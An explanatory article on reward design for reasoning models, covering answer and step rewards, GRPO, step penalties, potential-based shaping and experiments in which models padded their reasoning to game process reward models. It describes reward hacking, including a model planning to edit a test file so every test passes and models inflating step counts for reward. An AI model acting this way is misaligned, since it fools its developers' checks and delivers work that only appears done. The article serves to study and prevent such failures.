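# Negative rewards for bad reasoning steps in the training of language models

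## How steps and answers are scored when language models are trained

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Models built for mathematics, programming and similar problems usually write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers improve this working through reinforcement learning. After the model attempts a problem, a program or a second model scores the attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the first model's parameters to make higher-scoring text more likely.

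A training scheme can score only the final answer (an answer reward, which papers often call an outcome reward) or each step of the reasoning (a step reward, or process reward). A step is a sentence, a numbered line or a call to a tool such as a search engine. Many schemes combine the two rewards. In some of these, a bad step can score below zero (a step penalty), while the answer score is never negative.

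### One problem through one update

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, illustrates its method with a small algebra problem. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times the numerator. If the numerator is x, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 2(3x − 7), so 5x = 6x − 14, and x = 14.

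Suppose a model in training makes four attempts at this problem. The model acts as a policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. The attempts differ because the model draws tokens at random from those probabilities. All four reach 5x = 2(3x − 7) in four correct lines, but their later steps differ.

| Attempt | Line 5 | Line 6 | Answer reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
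| A | 5x = 6x − 14 | x = 14 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 5x = 6x − 7 | x = 7 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 5x = 6x + 14 | x = −14 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 5x = 6x + 14 | x = 14 | 1 | +1 |

Attempt D makes two sign errors that cancel, so it earns full marks for the answer.

Getting from the rewards to the last column takes three quantities. The return is the sum of all the rewards that one attempt receives:

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

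With an answer reward alone, only the last term can differ from zero. (Textbook reinforcement learning often shrinks rewards that arrive later, but Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that language-model training usually does not.) The baseline is a reference level for the return. One simple choice is the average over the G attempts at the same question, which here is 0.5:

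$$b = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

The advantage is how far an attempt did better or worse than that:

$$A_i = R_i - b$$

Its sign decides the direction of the update. In the basic rule that Lambert sets out, the change to the parameters θ is proportional to the advantage times the direction that would make the token more probable:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

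A positive advantage raises a token's probability, and a negative one lowers it. Subtracting a baseline makes individual updates less noisy without changing the expected update.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, takes the group average as its baseline and then divides by the spread of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

In the example the standard deviation is also 0.5, which gives the +1 and −1 in the table. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method, GRPO. The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates its baseline with a second network about as large as the policy, and GRPO saves the memory and computing that network needs. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts per question. It also limited the update with a clip, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one round, and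 a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

Dividing by the spread also gives a correct attempt a larger advantage when fewer attempts are right. The advantage is about 7.9 if only one attempt in 64 is right, against 1 if half are. Lambert describes this as a bias towards questions on which nearly all attempts earn the same reward, and some variants of GRPO drop the division. If all attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

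An answer reward gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Training makes the four good opening lines more likely twice and less likely twice, so the effects roughly cancel, which does little harm. But the line 5x = 6x + 14 also appears once in a rewarded attempt and once in an unrewarded one, so this batch does almost nothing to discourage the model from writing it.

### Scoring the steps

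A step reward is meant to fix that by scoring line 5 itself. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off between answer rewards and step rewards. Answer rewards are reliable when the checker is trustworthy, but they are sparse and don't show which steps helped. Step rewards are denser, but they usually come from a process reward model, which is a model trained to score each reasoning step. Such a model can be biased, badly calibrated and open to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

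How the step scores enter the update matters as much as having them. The simplest way is to fold them into one total. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) scores a step 1 if it matches the expected calculation and 0 if it does not, takes the share of correct steps, and mixes it with the answer reward:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

With λ = 0.5 and each line counted as a step, attempt D gets credit for five of its six lines, since its final "x = 14" matches. Its total is 0.92, and the average for the four attempts is 0.65. D therefore still has a positive advantage, and GRPO still makes its bad line more likely, as it would even at λ = 0.9.

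The alternative is to keep the scores where they belong. In the step version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a process reward model gives a reward at the end of each step, and the algorithm normalises these rewards across all steps of all attempts in the group. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards from that point on:

$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{\text{steps ending at or after } t} \tilde r_{i,\text{step}}$$

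A process reward model assigns each score to a single step, but the parameter update applies that score to the earlier steps as well. For example, a low score on line 5 counts against lines 1 to 5 and does not affect line 6.

It is not settled whether scoring steps works better than rewarding only the final answer. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) survey the field and conclude that process reward models, which score steps, are often better at picking the best of several finished attempts. They find the advantage "less clear" in reinforcement learning, where answer-level rewards sometimes work better and noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking.

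### Where step labels come from

Training a process reward model requires examples of good and bad steps, which people supplied at first. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that contained incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo before reaching the right solution. Every step before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and everything after it counted as incorrect. This gave 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

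Uesato and colleagues' two approaches produced similar rates of wrong answers but differed in how often a right answer came with faulty reasoning, as in attempt D. A model trained by reinforcement on final answers had a faulty step in 12.4% of its right-answer solutions, compared with 3.8% for one trained with step labels. These figures are rough. The first is 2.1% if both raters had to see the error and 22.8% if only one did. The training procedure generated 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the best score, and trained the model to imitate the result. It did not use step penalties.

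Six months later, Lightman and colleagues scaled up the human marking on harder competition-style problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The labelling instructions define a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to verify, a positive step as one that also makes progress towards the solution, and a negative step as anything else. Elsewhere the paper describes neutral as the label for ambiguous cases, such as a subtly misleading step. For most of the dataset the labeller stopped at the first negative step, so attempt D would get labels on lines 1 to 5 and none on line 6. The study used the process reward model to choose among many finished attempts, which solved 78.2% of a set of test problems, and did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions.

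Human marking is expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced it with sampling. To label a step, they had a second model continue the solution from that step eight times, and counted how many continuations reached the known answer. The soft label is the fraction that did:

$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{continuations that reach the right answer}}{N}$$

The step-scoring model was trained on hard labels, which are 1 if any continuation from a step succeeded and 0 if none did. After reinforcement learning on the resulting step scores, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B solved 33.0% of the competition problems, compared with 31.3% when trained with a reward model for whole answers.

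This changed what a label means. An annotator judges whether a step is correct, whereas sampled continuations measure whether it tends to lead to the right answer. Liu and colleagues call these "correctness" and "value", and point out that a logically correct step isn't necessarily more likely to lead to the right answer. An incorrect step can also receive a positive label. If just one of eight continuations from 5x = 6x + 14 repeats D's second slip and reaches 14, the hard label for that line is 1.

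*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) still uses sampling, applying it to writing software tests, and a manual check upheld 404 of 450 step labels. Newer projects also take labels from language models acting as judges. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for information and answer questions, people agreed with the judge on 84% of the steps in 50 sampled attempts. In a separate audit with a frontier model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.82 for answer steps but only 0.12 for thinking steps, though thinking steps made up just a tenth of the audit.

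Formal proof checkers are another source of step labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a written proof with a line in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can verify, and marks the first step that lacks justification. In one of its examples, a mathematically sound step was labeled a misapplied theorem because the Lean line named a library result in a form the software did not accept. A step penalty would give that sound step a negative score.

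The labels given to reasoning steps don't determine whether a reward is negative. Lambert gives the usual codes as −1 for an incorrect step, 0 for neutral and +1 for correct, but these numbers are only names for the classes. Lightman and colleagues use their model's probability that a step is positive as its score, which cannot go below zero. A low probability becomes a negative reward only if the developers choose to convert it.

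### Erroneous steps and unsafe steps

A "harmful" step can be either erroneous or unsafe. An erroneous step is wrong or makes a correct answer less likely. An unsafe step contains dangerous or deceptive content or plans misconduct, whether or not the answer is correct. A mistaken equation such as 5x = 6x + 14 is erroneous but not unsafe.

For example, a model might be trained to repair programs, with an answer reward of 1 if the program passes its tests. One attempt contains the step "I will edit the test file so that every test passes." The step may contain no false statement, and the plan works, so the attempt receives a reward of 1 and GRPO makes every token in it more likely, including the plan. Labelling by continuations would also give the step an excellent label, because most continuations from it would receive the reward. A penalty for erroneous steps can fail to discourage unsafe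 ones, or even make them more likely, unless a separate judge looks for unsafe content.

Measurements of what models write show the same split, with answers that can look safe after unsafe reasoning. *Chain of Risk* (2026) scores reasoning and answers separately on 20 safety principles, because either one can be worse than the other. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels individual steps, and found seven questions on which two models' answers got different safety verdicts. On two of the seven, the model with the safer answer had the larger share of harmful steps. This shows that the inversion happens, but the sample is too small to show how often. Reliable judges are also hard to find. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 models on judging the safety of prompts, reasoning and final responses, and reasoning was the hardest to judge.

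### Scores below zero

*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) describes a scheme in which step scores can be negative. It measures the average accuracy of continuations at each step, as in Math-Shepherd, but scores the change in accuracy from one step to the next. A step that cuts the success rate from 90% to 10% would get −0.8. The accuracy itself is never negative, so according to the paper, using it directly as the score cannot penalise a step that achieves nothing.

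*Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025), on training models to use search tools, scores the answer 0 or 1. Step scores are zero or below when the answer is wrong and zero or above when it is right. Under this rule, attempt D's bad line would not be penalized, and attempt B's four good lines could not score above zero.

Both designs can give steps negative scores, and the second keeps the answer score at zero or above. Attempts B and C got an advantage of −1 from an answer reward of 0, so GRPO can discourage a failure without a negative score. Why, then, would a designer allow negative scores for steps but not for answers?

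## What the arithmetic says about negative step scores and non-negative answer scores

An attempt at a problem has one final answer but any number of steps, and the number depends on what the model writes. Most of the case for putting the two scores on different scales follows from this. Let K be the number of steps in an attempt, s₁ to s_K the step scores, and a the answer score. The return is then

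$$R = a + \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

Suppose a developer moves the zero point of both scales, adding d to every answer score and c to every step score. Good steps still outrank bad ones, and right answers still outrank wrong ones. But the return becomes

$$R' = R + d + cK$$

Every attempt that reaches an answer gains the same d, so d cannot lift one of them above another. The term cK varies with length. Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, removes d but not c:

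$$R'_i - \text{mean}(R') = \big(R_i - \text{mean}(R)\big) + c\,\big(K_i - \text{mean}(K)\big)$$

Raising all the step scores therefore gives a bonus to longer-than-average attempts, and lowering them gives one to shorter attempts.

For example, suppose two attempts at a question both reach the right answer, which is worth 1. The first takes ten steps. The second takes the same ten steps and then adds ten sound but needless checks. A process reward model rates every step 0.9 out of 1.

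| Step scale | Score of a sound step | Return, 10 steps | Return, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 19 |
| −1 to 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| −0.9 to 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The process reward model's judgements are the same in all three rows. Training favours the padded attempt on the first scale, the short one on the second, and neither on the third.

The effect is familiar from older reinforcement learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describe tasks that give the same non-zero reward for every move. The best policy makes the episode last as long as possible if that reward is positive and ends it as soon as possible if it is negative. They also note that adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy in any task that ends.

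The standard cautionary example is a simulated bicycle from a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, which Klassen (2016) retells in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The experimenters rewarded the rider for heading towards the goal but did not punish it for heading away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius near the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each move scores −1, reaching the goal scores 100, and a developer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward and a move back then score 2 − 1 = 1 together, so enough repetitions outscore any reward at the goal. The fix here is a negative step score, since subtracting 3 for each move back returns the pair's total to −2, as it was before the developer added the bonus.

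Some algorithms set the zero point themselves. The step version of GRPO subtracts the average score of all the steps in the group, so a constant c added to every step score cancels out, and a step with the average score gets zero. Shifting the scores from "0 to 1" to "−1 to 0" therefore has no effect. Padding can still raise the total, because a needless step adds to it if it scores above the group average. Even in a group where every step is sound, the steps with the lowest ratings get negative scores.

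### Why a zero can already be a penalty

The answer score behaves differently. We can compare two ways of scoring four attempts at one question, where only the first attempt is right.

| Score for a wrong answer | Answer rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| −1 | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −0.50 | 0.866 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

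The advantages are identical under both schemes, and would be the same if a right answer scored 100 and a wrong one 99. In each case, GRPO makes the three failures less likely. In variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, the second scheme doubles all four advantages. This makes the updates larger, or gives the answer score more weight relative to the step scores, but doesn't change the sign of any advantage.

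Training can make text less likely even when its score is positive. Bista's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a group of attempts with rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. Their advantages are about +0.91, −1.51, −0.30 and +0.91, so the partly correct attempt becomes less likely despite its reward of 0.5.

Some authors already use the word "penalty" in this relative sense. *Every Step Counts* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, gives a score of zero to any step that fails a syntax check or repeats an earlier one, and calls these steps "strictly penalized". The word is accurate if the algorithm compares each step's score with those of other steps. If it only added the scores together, a zero would withhold a reward without subtracting anything, and a model could write any number of invalid steps without lowering its return.

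A negative answer score also doesn't help when all four attempts are wrong, because the model learns no more from four scores of −1 than from four zeros. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a 0-or-1 answer reward with step scores, so in such a group the model learns from the differences in step scores.

### When the sign of the answer score does matter

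This assumes that every attempt receives an answer score, that the score counts in full no matter when it arrives, and that the algorithm adds it to the step scores. If any of these assumptions fails, the sign matters.

Some attempts end without an answer, because they hit a length limit or because the model gives up. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, and a group contains one right attempt, two wrong ones and one unfinished one. The mean is −0.25, and the advantages are +1.51 for the right attempt, −0.90 for each wrong one and +0.30 for the unfinished one. GRPO would therefore make ending without an answer more likely. If a wrong answer scored 0 instead, the unfinished attempt would get −0.58, the same as the wrong ones.

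If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an unfinished attempt 0, answering scores higher on average than not finishing only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A developer may want this, for instance when a wrong answer does more damage than no answer. Otherwise, the developer can score unfinished attempts −1 as well, the same as wrong answers.

Discounting shrinks rewards that arrive later, so a model heading for a wrong answer that scores −1 can raise its return by delaying the answer. If each step multiplies later rewards by 0.99, the −1 counts as −0.90 after 10 steps and only −0.37 after 100. A final 0 stays 0 however late it arrives, so delaying it gains nothing, and a final +1 is worth more the sooner it arrives. *Every Step Counts* is one paper that uses discounting, in the outcome part of its credit assignment.

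Multiplying the two scores is riskier. If the steps total −2 and the answer scores −1, the product is +2, the same as for good steps that total 2 and a right answer that scores 1. Keeping the answer score at 0 or 1 prevents this, but if the steps total −2, a right answer gives −2 and a wrong answer gives 0, so the wrong answer scores higher.

Multiplying two scores is safe when neither can be negative. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a common rule of this kind for search agents, which are models that look up documents before they answer. The answer score is an F1 score, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the words of the answer match those of the reference answer. The training code multiplies it by a format score of either 0 or 1, so an answer in the wrong format scores 0.

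### What step penalties cost

Lowering the step scores protects against padding, but the same arithmetic can make a model stop too soon. Suppose a right answer earns 5. The model could answer now with a 50% chance of being right, or write four more steps and raise the chance to 60%. The extra steps add 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the expected answer reward, or 0.125 each. If the expected penalty per step is above 0.125, answering now has the higher return, although the answer will be wrong more often. In general, for n extra steps that raise the chance of success by ΔP, with a right answer worth V, stopping early pays when

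$$\text{expected penalty per step} > \frac{V \, \Delta P}{n}$$

False alarms count towards the expected penalty. If a process reward model wrongly flags 15% of sound steps and each flag subtracts 1 from the reward, four sound steps lose 0.6 on average, more than the 0.5 they add. Reducing the reward for a right answer from 5 to 1 lowers the threshold to 0.025, which one false alarm in every 40 steps is enough to reach.

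The penalty probably does the most harm on hard problems, where a solver may need many steps before its chances improve much. When extra steps bring no improvement, ΔP is zero and any penalty favors dropping them, which is usually what the developer wanted. But a flat penalty per step applies equally to useful checking and padding.

*PiCA* (2026) includes a small test of such a penalty. It compares search agents trained on the F1 score of the answer alone, on F1 plus a negative reward for every search, and on both of these plus the paper's own step reward. The penalty made training converge markedly faster, but performance collapsed after training step 100 in the run with only F1 and the penalty. The run that also had the paper's step reward did not collapse. One would expect this pattern if the penalty came to outweigh the value of searching, but the comparison does not isolate the cause.

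The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning in a small grid world, with feedback from an error-prone language model. Some form of step penalty was essential to prevent reward hacking. But when the feedback served directly as the reward, many of the flat penalties the researchers tried kept the agent from converging. Performance depended less on the size of the penalty when the reward was the difference between the values of successive states.

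### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewarding differences between states has a theory behind it, called potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a developer can add to a task without changing which policy is best. Their answer starts from a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. For a language model, the state is the question plus the text so far. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

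$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, and equals 1 if there is no discounting.

Suppose there is no discounting and the potential is the chance of reaching the right answer from the current text. An attempt starts at 0.5, a good step takes it to 0.9, a mistake takes it down to 0.1, and then it ends. The first two extra rewards are +0.4 and −0.8. A finished attempt has a potential of zero, so the last one is −0.1. The total is −0.5. An attempt with thirty steps, or with no mistakes, would also total −0.5, because every potential between the first and the last enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the general result for an episode of N moves, where U is the original return:

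$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for all attempts at one question, so it doesn't affect how they rank. The final potential can change the ranking because different attempts end in different states, so it has to be zero. Grześ gives a counterexample with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the potentials included, moving from a state with potential zero to the first earns 1,000γ, and moving to the second earns 100 + 10γ. The first therefore earns more for any γ above 10/99, even though its original reward is 0. Müller and Kudenko add that the final potential must also be zero when training cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. For language models, this includes attempts that reach the length limit.

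If the total never changes, the benefit has to come from where the rewards fall. With the chance of success as the potential, the rewards from any step onwards add up to

$$a - \Phi(\text{text before the step})$$

If a step is taken when the chance of a right answer is 0.9 and the attempt ends wrong, the step gets −0.9. If the chance is 0.1 and the attempt ends right, the step gets +0.9. Each point in the text therefore has its own baseline, so a mistake is penalized more when the attempt was going well than when it was already failing.

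Exact shaping has no effect on training if GRPO first adds up all of an attempt's rewards, because shaping then adds the same −Φ(s₀) to every attempt at the question, and subtracting the group average removes it. Shaping can help only if the algorithm credits each step with the rewards that follow it. *TACO* (2026), on training models to use tools, has a step reward of the right form, the change in a trial answer's correctness from before the tool call to after it. But the paper applies this reward to whole attempts under GRPO's normalisation, and the trial answer only approximates the chance of success. It therefore offers the theory as "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee".

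According to Klassen's slides, an exact form is not enough without discounting, because the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually ends the episode. Müller and Kudenko show that, with discounting, real progress can earn a negative score. At γ = 0.99, a step that raises the chance of success from 0.900 to 0.905 gets a score of 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.900, or about −0.004.

The theorem also concerns only which policy is best, not how soon training will find it. Müller and Kudenko tested training speed on a 25 by 25 grid with the ideal potential, which is the value of each square under perfect play. Training worked well when the learner's initial value estimates were all 0.01, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when they were all −1 or all 1.

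Müller and Kudenko point out that with the ideal potential, every best move scores exactly zero and every other move scores below zero. In theory, then, a developer who knew the ideal values should give good steps zero and bad steps a penalty. Developers of language models don't know these values. They usually estimate the current model's chance of success instead, and on that measure a good step can score above zero.

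Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy come out best in some task, unless the developer can assume more about the task. A flat penalty of 0.1 per step does not have the safe form unless the last step adds back the total deducted. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) applies the same test to automatically generated rewards, some of which include penalties for stagnation, and concludes that they are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. A one-time bonus for a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which attempts rank highest. Bonuses at every step are worse because they can favour long attempts or late stopping.

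A developer may want the step scores to change the best policy. For example, a fixed penalty for each step is a direct way to favor short reasoning as well as right answers. The guarantee that the best policy stays the same matters to a developer who wants the step scores only to help the model find right answers.

### Published scoring rules and the reasons given for them

Several published schemes combine signed step scores with a non-negative answer score. The papers explain the step penalty more often than the pairing. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* gives the clearest explanation, arguing that a step score that is never negative cannot penalise useless steps. It uses the usual answer reward of 1 or 0 without giving a separate reason. Judging from the arithmetic, the likely reason is that an answer checker naturally produces 1 or 0, and moving the zero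 point would rarely change anything.

In its basic form, this scheme is close to potential-based shaping. Its step scores add up to the final result minus the success rate at the first point measured, so extra steps in between add nothing to the total. The final potential is not always zero, but this does no harm because it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it only counts the answer a second time.

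Most changes in the success rate were close to zero, which left little to learn from, so the method adds a look-ahead. A step that changes almost nothing receives a reduced copy of the next large change, if one follows soon enough. The step scores then no longer sum to the overall change in the success rate. Suppose two flat steps precede a step that raises the success rate by 0.8, and each step of distance multiplies the credit by 0.9. The three steps earn 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80, or 2.17 in total instead of 0.8. On a set of 500 competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the look-ahead averaged 2,400 tokens and 82.2% accuracy, against 2,990 tokens and 81.1% without it. The responses were shorter even though the rule rewards flat steps before a large gain. Part of the reason may be that it also penalizes flat steps before a large drop.

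*SAAS* (2026) trains search agents and applies its penalty only to some attempts. The answer score is F1, chosen because it gives a smoother signal than right or wrong. For questions that the method classes as answerable without searching, the reward for an attempt with N searches is

$$R = \text{F1} - \alpha N \quad \text{if F1} = 1, \qquad R = \text{F1} \quad \text{otherwise}$$

where α sets the size of the penalty. The stated reason for not charging every search equally is that questions differ in how much searching they need. The condition on F1 has a side effect that follows from the formula. If α were 0.1, a perfect answer after four searches would earn 0.6, while a slightly wrong answer with an F1 of 0.8 would keep all of its 0.8. The penalty has to be small, or near misses will outscore right answers.

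Other designs limit the reward for good steps. *StepSearch* (2025) scores each search by its information gain minus a penalty for redundancy. The gain measures how much the new documents improve on the best match found so far, so fetching the same document again adds no gain, and the penalty can make the score negative.

*Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025) rates the steps of agents that operate software. In a task of five correct steps, each is worth 1/5, and an incorrect step made when four more are still needed is worth −1/4. The stated reason is that good steps help to finish the task and bad ones hinder it. Although the rating instructions do not mention it, the step scores of a fully correct attempt add up to 1 however many steps there are, so splitting the work into more steps earns nothing extra.

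A scale with both signs does not guarantee this. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gives each sentence of the reasoning +1 if it is faithful to the source text and −1 if it is not. Twenty faithful but pointless sentences would earn 20 points, and the experiments did find models writing correct steps that added no information. The method therefore includes a further penalty for sentences that contribute nothing new. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removes the incentive to add such steps with a rule called Clip, which gives good steps zero and poor steps negative scores.

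Bista's textbook presents a scale with no positive side at all. The answer scores 1 or 0, and each step scores the logarithm of the process reward model's probability that the step is correct:

$$r_t = \log q(\text{step } t \text{ is correct})$$

The score is the logarithm of a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so the score cannot exceed zero. Bista gives no reason for this sign. A possible reason is that adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps are correct, the total is the logarithm of the chance that the whole chain is sound.

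This scheme penalizes length. A step rated 95% likely to be correct scores −0.05, so twenty of them total −1.03 and cancel the reward for a right answer. With equal weights on steps and answer, a right solution in forty such steps has a return of −1.05. A wrong one-line guess rated at 50% has a higher return, −0.69. Bista recommends that the answer term usually dominate the mixture. In this example, the answer would need at least 1.4 times the weight of the steps for the forty-step solution to have the higher return.

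## Experiments on padding when good steps earn points

In October 2024, Gao and colleagues showed that padding can badly damage a model when sound steps earn points. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics questions. An answer reward alone raised its accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 24.90% to 30.58%. When they added the raw scores of a process reward model, accuracy fell to 11.16% after one pass through the training questions, less than half its accuracy before training.

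The process reward model started from the same small model and was trained on Math-Shepherd-style labels. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, so no step could lose points. In the main experiments a right answer earned 5 points, so six steps rated 0.9 earned more, 5.4 in total.

One of the trained model's solutions shows the padding it learned. The problem is to find the tenth term of a sequence that begins 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The solution opens with "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", steps that name a task without doing it, and the process reward model gave the first five steps between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps consist of a single word or an emoji. The total return was 146.42. No step can score more than 1, so even if a right answer added to the return, the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

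The process reward model made two different errors. It gave empty planning steps close to the maximum score. It scored the later junk steps low, at 0.12 to 0.20, but these scores were still positive and so added to the return. A better reward model might correct the ratings of the planning steps, but only a different zero point would stop the junk steps from adding to the return.

Gao and colleagues also tested the scoring rule without training. They took a solution to a word problem about baseball cards and padded it by hand in three ways: with lines such as "Step done", with copies of a middle step, and with copies of the final sentence. With raw step scores, the solutions padded with nonsense lines or a repeated middle step got much higher returns than the original. Subtracting a fixed amount for each step did not remove the advantage. Dividing by the number of steps also failed in one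 case, because enough copies of the final sentence raised the average.

### Capping the scores or making them cancel

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and then cuts off everything above zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.8, for example, steps rated 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 would get 0, 0 and −0.60. Good steps earn nothing, so well-rated filler earns nothing, and low-rated steps lose points. In the test with hand-padded solutions, the clipped return fell as the padding grew. The threshold must be below the scores of most sound steps. Otherwise Clip penalizes nearly every step and, according to the arithmetic, risks making the model stop too soon.

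Delta lets good steps keep positive scores but makes the total cancel. In a solution of K steps, each step's reward is its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets no step reward, because the answer reward already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score:

$$d_k = r_k - r_{k+1}\ \ (k < K-1), \qquad d_{K-1} = r_{K-1}, \qquad d_K = 0$$

Adding up the rewards from step k onwards, every later score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

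$$(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_k$$

The return from any step before the last is therefore that step's score plus the answer reward, however many steps follow. Suppose five steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6. Their Delta rewards are 0.1, 0.5, −0.4, 0.7 and 0, which total 0.9, the first step's score. From the third step onwards, they total 0.3, the third step's score.

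The individual rewards look odd. The second step gets 0.5 because a worse step follows it, and the weak third step gets −0.4 because a better one follows. These rewards make sense only if the algorithm credits each step with all the rewards from that step on. Delta credits a step with its own score, whereas the potential-based rewards described earlier credit it with the improvement it makes.

The formula leaves a small incentive to keep writing. Another well-rated step gives a return up to 1 higher than finishing, which earns no step reward. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive, because clipped scores are never above zero.

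The full comparison on MATH used both greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and sampling, which draws tokens at random, as in training.

| Reward in training | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampling accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Answer reward | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Answer reward + learned score for the whole solution | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Answer reward + raw step scores, after epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
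| Answer reward + normalised step scores, after epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Answer reward + normalised step scores, after epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Answer reward + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Answer reward + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Answer reward + Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Clip alone did not beat the answer reward on greedy decoding, though it was 1.35 points better on sampling. The two repairs together gained 0.86 points on greedy decoding, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems. The paper gives one figure for each scheme and no spread over repeated runs, so chance could explain the order of the best four schemes on greedy decoding, but it could hardly explain a fall to 11% or 12%.

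Gao and colleagues followed the method in *DeepSeekMath* to normalise the scores. The model did reasonably well for two epochs before its accuracy collapsed, which fits the earlier point that filler still earns reward if it scores above the average.

Gao and colleagues then trained six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with Clip and Delta together. Compared with training on the answer reward alone, sampling accuracy on MATH rose for all six, by 0.41 to 1.84 points. Greedy accuracy rose for five and fell by 0.42 points for the sixth. The repairs therefore mostly prevent the damage that raw step scores do, and in these experiments step scores add only a small benefit beyond the answer reward.

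### Dividing by the number of steps

A simpler idea is to reward the share of steps that are correct, which cannot exceed 1 however long the solution is. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and without an answer key. A process reward model checked the steps and then gave a verdict on the whole solution. The verdict made up 60% of the reward and the share of correct steps made up 40%.

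The model learned to split simple operations, such as basic additions, into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 by training step 270. Extra correct steps raise the average when a solution contains a mistake. With one wrong step, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 94.7% to 97.4%. The incentive to add steps is much weaker than with a sum, but it was enough to change the model's writing. The averaged reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four the study compared.

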